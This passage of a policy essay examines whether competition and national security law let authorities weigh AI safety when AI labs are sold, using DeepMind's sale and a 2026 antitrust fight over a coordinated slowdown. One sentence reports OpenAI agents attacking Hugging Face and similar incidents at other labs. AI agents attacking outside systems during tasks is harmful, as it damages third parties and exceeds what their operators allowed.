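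These five features can combine in 32 ways, and with only five cases, nobody can separate the effect of one feature from the others. The cost of keeping each promise may explain the results just as well. SoftBank wanted Arm to grow, and Google could afford to keep Fitbit's health data out of its adverts. Unilever clashed with Ben & Jerry's board when the board's decisions threatened its business in Israel. OpenAI's two delayed releases would be a better test of whether a company will keep a safety promise that costs it money, if OpenAI disclosed how long the delays lasted and how much it lost.

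## Whether a later review could judge safety

California can sue OpenAI partly because OpenAI made public statements about safety. If a lab's owner had made no public promises about safety, an authority reviewing the purchase later would need some other legal reason to consider it. Competition law provides a narrow one. National security law applies to more sales of AI labs, but it covers only some of safety researchers' concerns.

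### Safety as a form of quality

Merger control protects customers against higher prices, lower quality, less choice and less innovation. Safety can count as quality if customers care about it and can judge it. A hospital choosing between two AI models may prefer the one that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses. If one developer buys the other, the merged company has less reason to keep reducing those mistakes, and an authority could object to that as it would to a price rise.

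Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to "make safety something on which AI companies compete", according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An authority reviewing the purchase of a lab that competes on safety could argue that competitors would no longer have to match it. The authority would need evidence that customers had chosen between labs based on safety.

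But much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who never bought it. Suppose a lab spends £10 per customer on testing, which prevents £4 of harm to the customer and £50 of harm to everyone else. Another company acquires the lab, stops the testing and cuts the price by £5. Each customer is £1 better off and other people are £50 worse off per customer, but an authority that considered only customers would record a small improvement.

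American courts have also been unwilling to accept safety as an excuse for restricting competition. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a Supreme Court case in which an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public, and the court rejected the argument. The case concerned an agreement, not a merger, but a buyer who defended an anticompetitive merger by arguing that it would make AI safer would probably meet the same objection. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks that weighing lost competition against other kinds of benefit is "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies".

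### Public interest and national security

British ministers could quickly add AI safety to the public interest grounds on which they can intervene in mergers. In October 2008 they added the stability of the financial system so that Lloyds TSB could buy HBOS during the banking crisis. A new ground would not let them reopen old sales, though, because the four-month limit on reviewing completed mergers would still apply.

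The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, gives ministers a separate power. AI is one of 17 sectors in which buyers must notify the government, according to Kingsley Napley's *AI and national security* (2024). The duty covers purchases of more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, whatever the buyer's nationality, and the law firm Macfarlanes notes that there is no minimum turnover. A lab with no revenue can therefore fall under the Act, even though it would not meet the CMA's turnover test. A deal that needs approval but closes without it is void. The buyer also risks a fine of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher, according to Shoosmiths' *National Security & Investment Act (updated)*, and criminal penalties include up to five years in prison.

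Ministers can also call in a deal that has already closed. They must do so within six months of becoming aware of it and within five years of completion, according to the law firm Katten. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer skipped a required notification. The power covers deals completed on or after 12 November 2020. Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, the five years for deals that closed before the Act took effect run from the day it did, so ministers will lose the power to call those in at the start of January 2027.

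The six-month limit usually matters more than the five-year one. Publicity in a national newspaper can be enough to put the government on notice, according to Gateley's *A guide to the National Security and Investment Act 2021*, and the sale of a well-known lab would make the papers the same day. Ministers also seldom call in deals that companies have not notified. They called in 56 deals in the year to March 2025, and the companies had notified 49 of them.

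Reverse acquihires are harder to classify. Ministers can call in purchases of assets, including intellectual property, for review, but buyers don't have to notify the government, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Wide-Ranging New UK National Security Regime Comes Into Force* explains. A deal like Microsoft's with Inflection would probably count as an asset purchase because it included a licence.

Under the Act, ministers weigh factors such as who the buyer is and how much control it gains. Their review overlaps with safety where a lab's models could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Ministers can attach conditions to a deal, and a condition requiring strict security around a lab's models would also make the lab safer. They would find it much harder to justify a condition protecting an ethics board, unless they could show that closing the board would endanger the country.

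Other countries' laws have similar limits. The American committee that reviews foreign investment examines foreign buyers, so it would have no role if Google bought a lab in California. China's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus followed a security review, and the Chinese government is not known to have considered how Manus governed its AI agents.

### A sale like DeepMind's today

If Google bought a lab like DeepMind now, it would almost certainly have to notify the British government and wait for approval, because it would be buying all of a British AI company. The lab's low revenue would not matter. But the Act's regulations define the AI sector as technology for identifying or tracking people, objects and events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A lab doing general research could argue that it falls outside this definition, though ministers could still call in the sale.

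Ministers would probably approve the deal, since Google is an American company and the United States is an ally. The CMA could also review it under the newer hybrid test. Neither would have a clear reason to ask whether the ethics board would survive. Ministers cannot call in the original 2014 purchase because it is nearly seven years too old.

### Whether independence makes a lab safer

Even an authority with the power to consider safety would have to decide whether a lab is safer on its own, and people who worry about AI disagree about this.

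DeepMind's founders believed that independence would help with safety, and spent years trying to get it. A separate lab can keep a mission that an owner might drop. Separate labs can also try different safety methods, and researchers who object to one lab's choices can move to another. Amodei argues that a careful lab can push others to follow. The best evidence for this came within a day of his essay, when Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators employee-like access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). That promise does not show that any models became safer.

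Amodei's essay also contains evidence against relying on separate labs. He writes that incidents like the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If labs with different owners and missions make the same mistakes, their differences may offer less protection than the argument for separate labs implies.

The opposing argument is that a merger can reduce racing. Suppose two labs each have a model ready and could spend three more months testing it. If both wait, each earns 50. If both release now, each earns 40. If only one waits, it earns 20 and the other earns 70. Each lab does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release and both earn less than if they had waited. A single owner of both labs would earn 100 if both waited and at most 90 otherwise, so it would have both wait.

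Felstead reports that Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors described this kind of race as a collective action problem. They wanted labs to cooperate, not merge. The closest thing to a formal argument for fewer labs is *Racing to the Precipice*, a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which adding teams to a race can increase the risk of disaster. A rich owner can also afford to hold back a product, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon.

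The argument for fewer labs has a practical weakness, because merging two labs out of five leaves four that can still race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, describes "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" already racing for market share. The purchase of DeepMind did not reduce the number of labs for long. Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman helped to fund OpenAI four months after they both attended the ethics board's only meeting.

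Nobody has measured the effect of ownership on safety. The racing argument is stronger in theory than as a defence of any actual purchase, because no buyer has come close to owning all the leading labs.

### The 2026 argument over a slowdown

Labs can also try to agree to stop racing without merging, but competition law is an obstacle. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case it became necessary. In September Amodei called for labs to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging", and according to Constantin he wanted a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace over nine hours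 one Saturday.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause this way, since the labs would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

He discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but no lab can count on the others to do so. A signed agreement with inspections and penalties would make the pause more likely to hold, but those terms would also help a court find the agreement illegal.

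About a week after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Their complaint draws on the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A slowdown that delayed better models would hurt these subscribers, while much of its benefit would go to people who pay the labs nothing.

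FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was hostile to an exemption, saying as a personal opinion that companies asking for one alongside new regulations wanted to protect themselves from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies are seeking a broad exemption, which is far more than permission to talk. A right to compare test results would threaten competition much less than a right to agree on release dates.

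Others think the labs need no exemption. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed one, though several wanted guidance from the agencies. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A lab can do that work alone, but this doesn't solve the problem of a binding pause. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that orders labs to stop at set danger levels, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

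Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against anticompetitive agreements, does not apply to agreements between a parent company and a subsidiary it wholly owns. Google and DeepMind can therefore agree to delay a model without breaking section 1, while two independent labs that made the same agreement might be sued. If an authority separated DeepMind from Google, it might increase competition but also make it legally risky for them to agree on a delay.

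### A review of DeepMind at five and ten years

A reviewer could collect useful facts without settling that dispute. Suppose the 2014 sale had included reviews of DeepMind's safety governance in January 2019 and January 2024. The table shows what outsiders now know about each date.

| Measure | January 2019 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research publication | Lab known for open publishing | Stricter review of papers reported in 2025 |
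| Share of staff working on safety | Not public | Not public |
| Ethics board meetings since the sale | One | One |
| Limits on weapons and surveillance | Terms secret, no confirmed breach | Terms secret, no confirmed breach |
| Who could delay a release | No known outsider | No known outsider |

The 2019 review would have come two months after DeepMind announced that its health team was moving to Google, so reviewers could have asked why the independent panel was closing. The 2024 review would have come too early, four months before Google DeepMind published its first safety framework and 13 months before Google dropped its list of banned AI uses. Reviews triggered by events, such as a change to the use restrictions or the 2023 merger with Google Brain, would have caught more than reviews on fixed dates.

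The text of the 2014 agreement would be the most valuable document for a reviewer to obtain. It would let them check whether Google had to keep the ethics board running and whether the ban covered all military work. They could use those answers to assess whether Google kept its word, and wouldn't have to estimate what would have happened without the acquisition.

A reviewer would need to compare DeepMind with independent labs to find out whether the purchase made it less safe. If the share of staff working on safety fell from 10% to 6% at DeepMind and from 10% to an average of 8% at three independent labs, the purchase would seem to explain two of the four percentage points DeepMind lost. But if the three labs ended at 3%, 8% and 13%, DeepMind's 6% would be well within their range.

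The available comparisons are poor. OpenAI's founding may have been partly a reaction to Google's purchase of DeepMind, so reviewers cannot use it to judge what the industry would have looked like without the sale. Google Brain had the same owner as DeepMind but no known promises of independence, so comparing the two before 2023 would help reviewers assess the effect of the promises but not of the purchase. The number of safety researchers is also an uncertain measure, since a lab can hire more of them and ignore their advice.

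A record without serious accidents would prove little either. If one owner's lab had a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and another's had a 2% chance, their chances of getting through ten years without one would be 90% and 82%. A reviewer who saw no accidents could hardly tell which lab was safer. Nor could a reviewer establish how much Hassabis achieved through private conversations, unless people had kept notes.

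### What scheduled reviews would cost

A buyer would pay less for a lab that it might have to give up. If a lab is worth $500 million to the buyer and a review has a 10% chance of forcing a resale at a loss of $300 million, the expected loss is $30 million, or 6% of the lab's value. Buyers can reduce the equivalent risk under the National Security and Investment Act by notifying a deal voluntarily, as the law firm Michelmores describes, but nobody can give advance clearance for how a lab will behave in ten years. A buyer might also absorb the lab quickly, so that separating it would be impractical by the time of the review.

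Founders would bear part of the cost through lower prices, and some might lose a sale. Studies of start-up funding conflict, so it is hard to tell how many fewer labs investors would fund. The cost would be smaller if reviewers could only publish findings or extend existing promises. Founders could also write the review into the contract, which would limit the cost to those who wanted a review.

Giving the review weak powers would save buyers money but might make it pointless. Karpf points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. DeepMind's health panel had access and could publish criticism, but it could not stop the company from closing the panel.

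Reviewers would also need technical expertise. Competition officials can read contracts and sales data, but few can judge whether a lab tested a model properly. Amodei's proposal to give evaluators desks, badges and company laptops would bring in people who can, and they would see decisions as the lab made them. A reviewer who arrived every five years would depend on whatever records the lab had kept. Technical reviewers may come under scrutiny themselves. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation of the leading American labs also covers METR, an organisation that evaluates their models.
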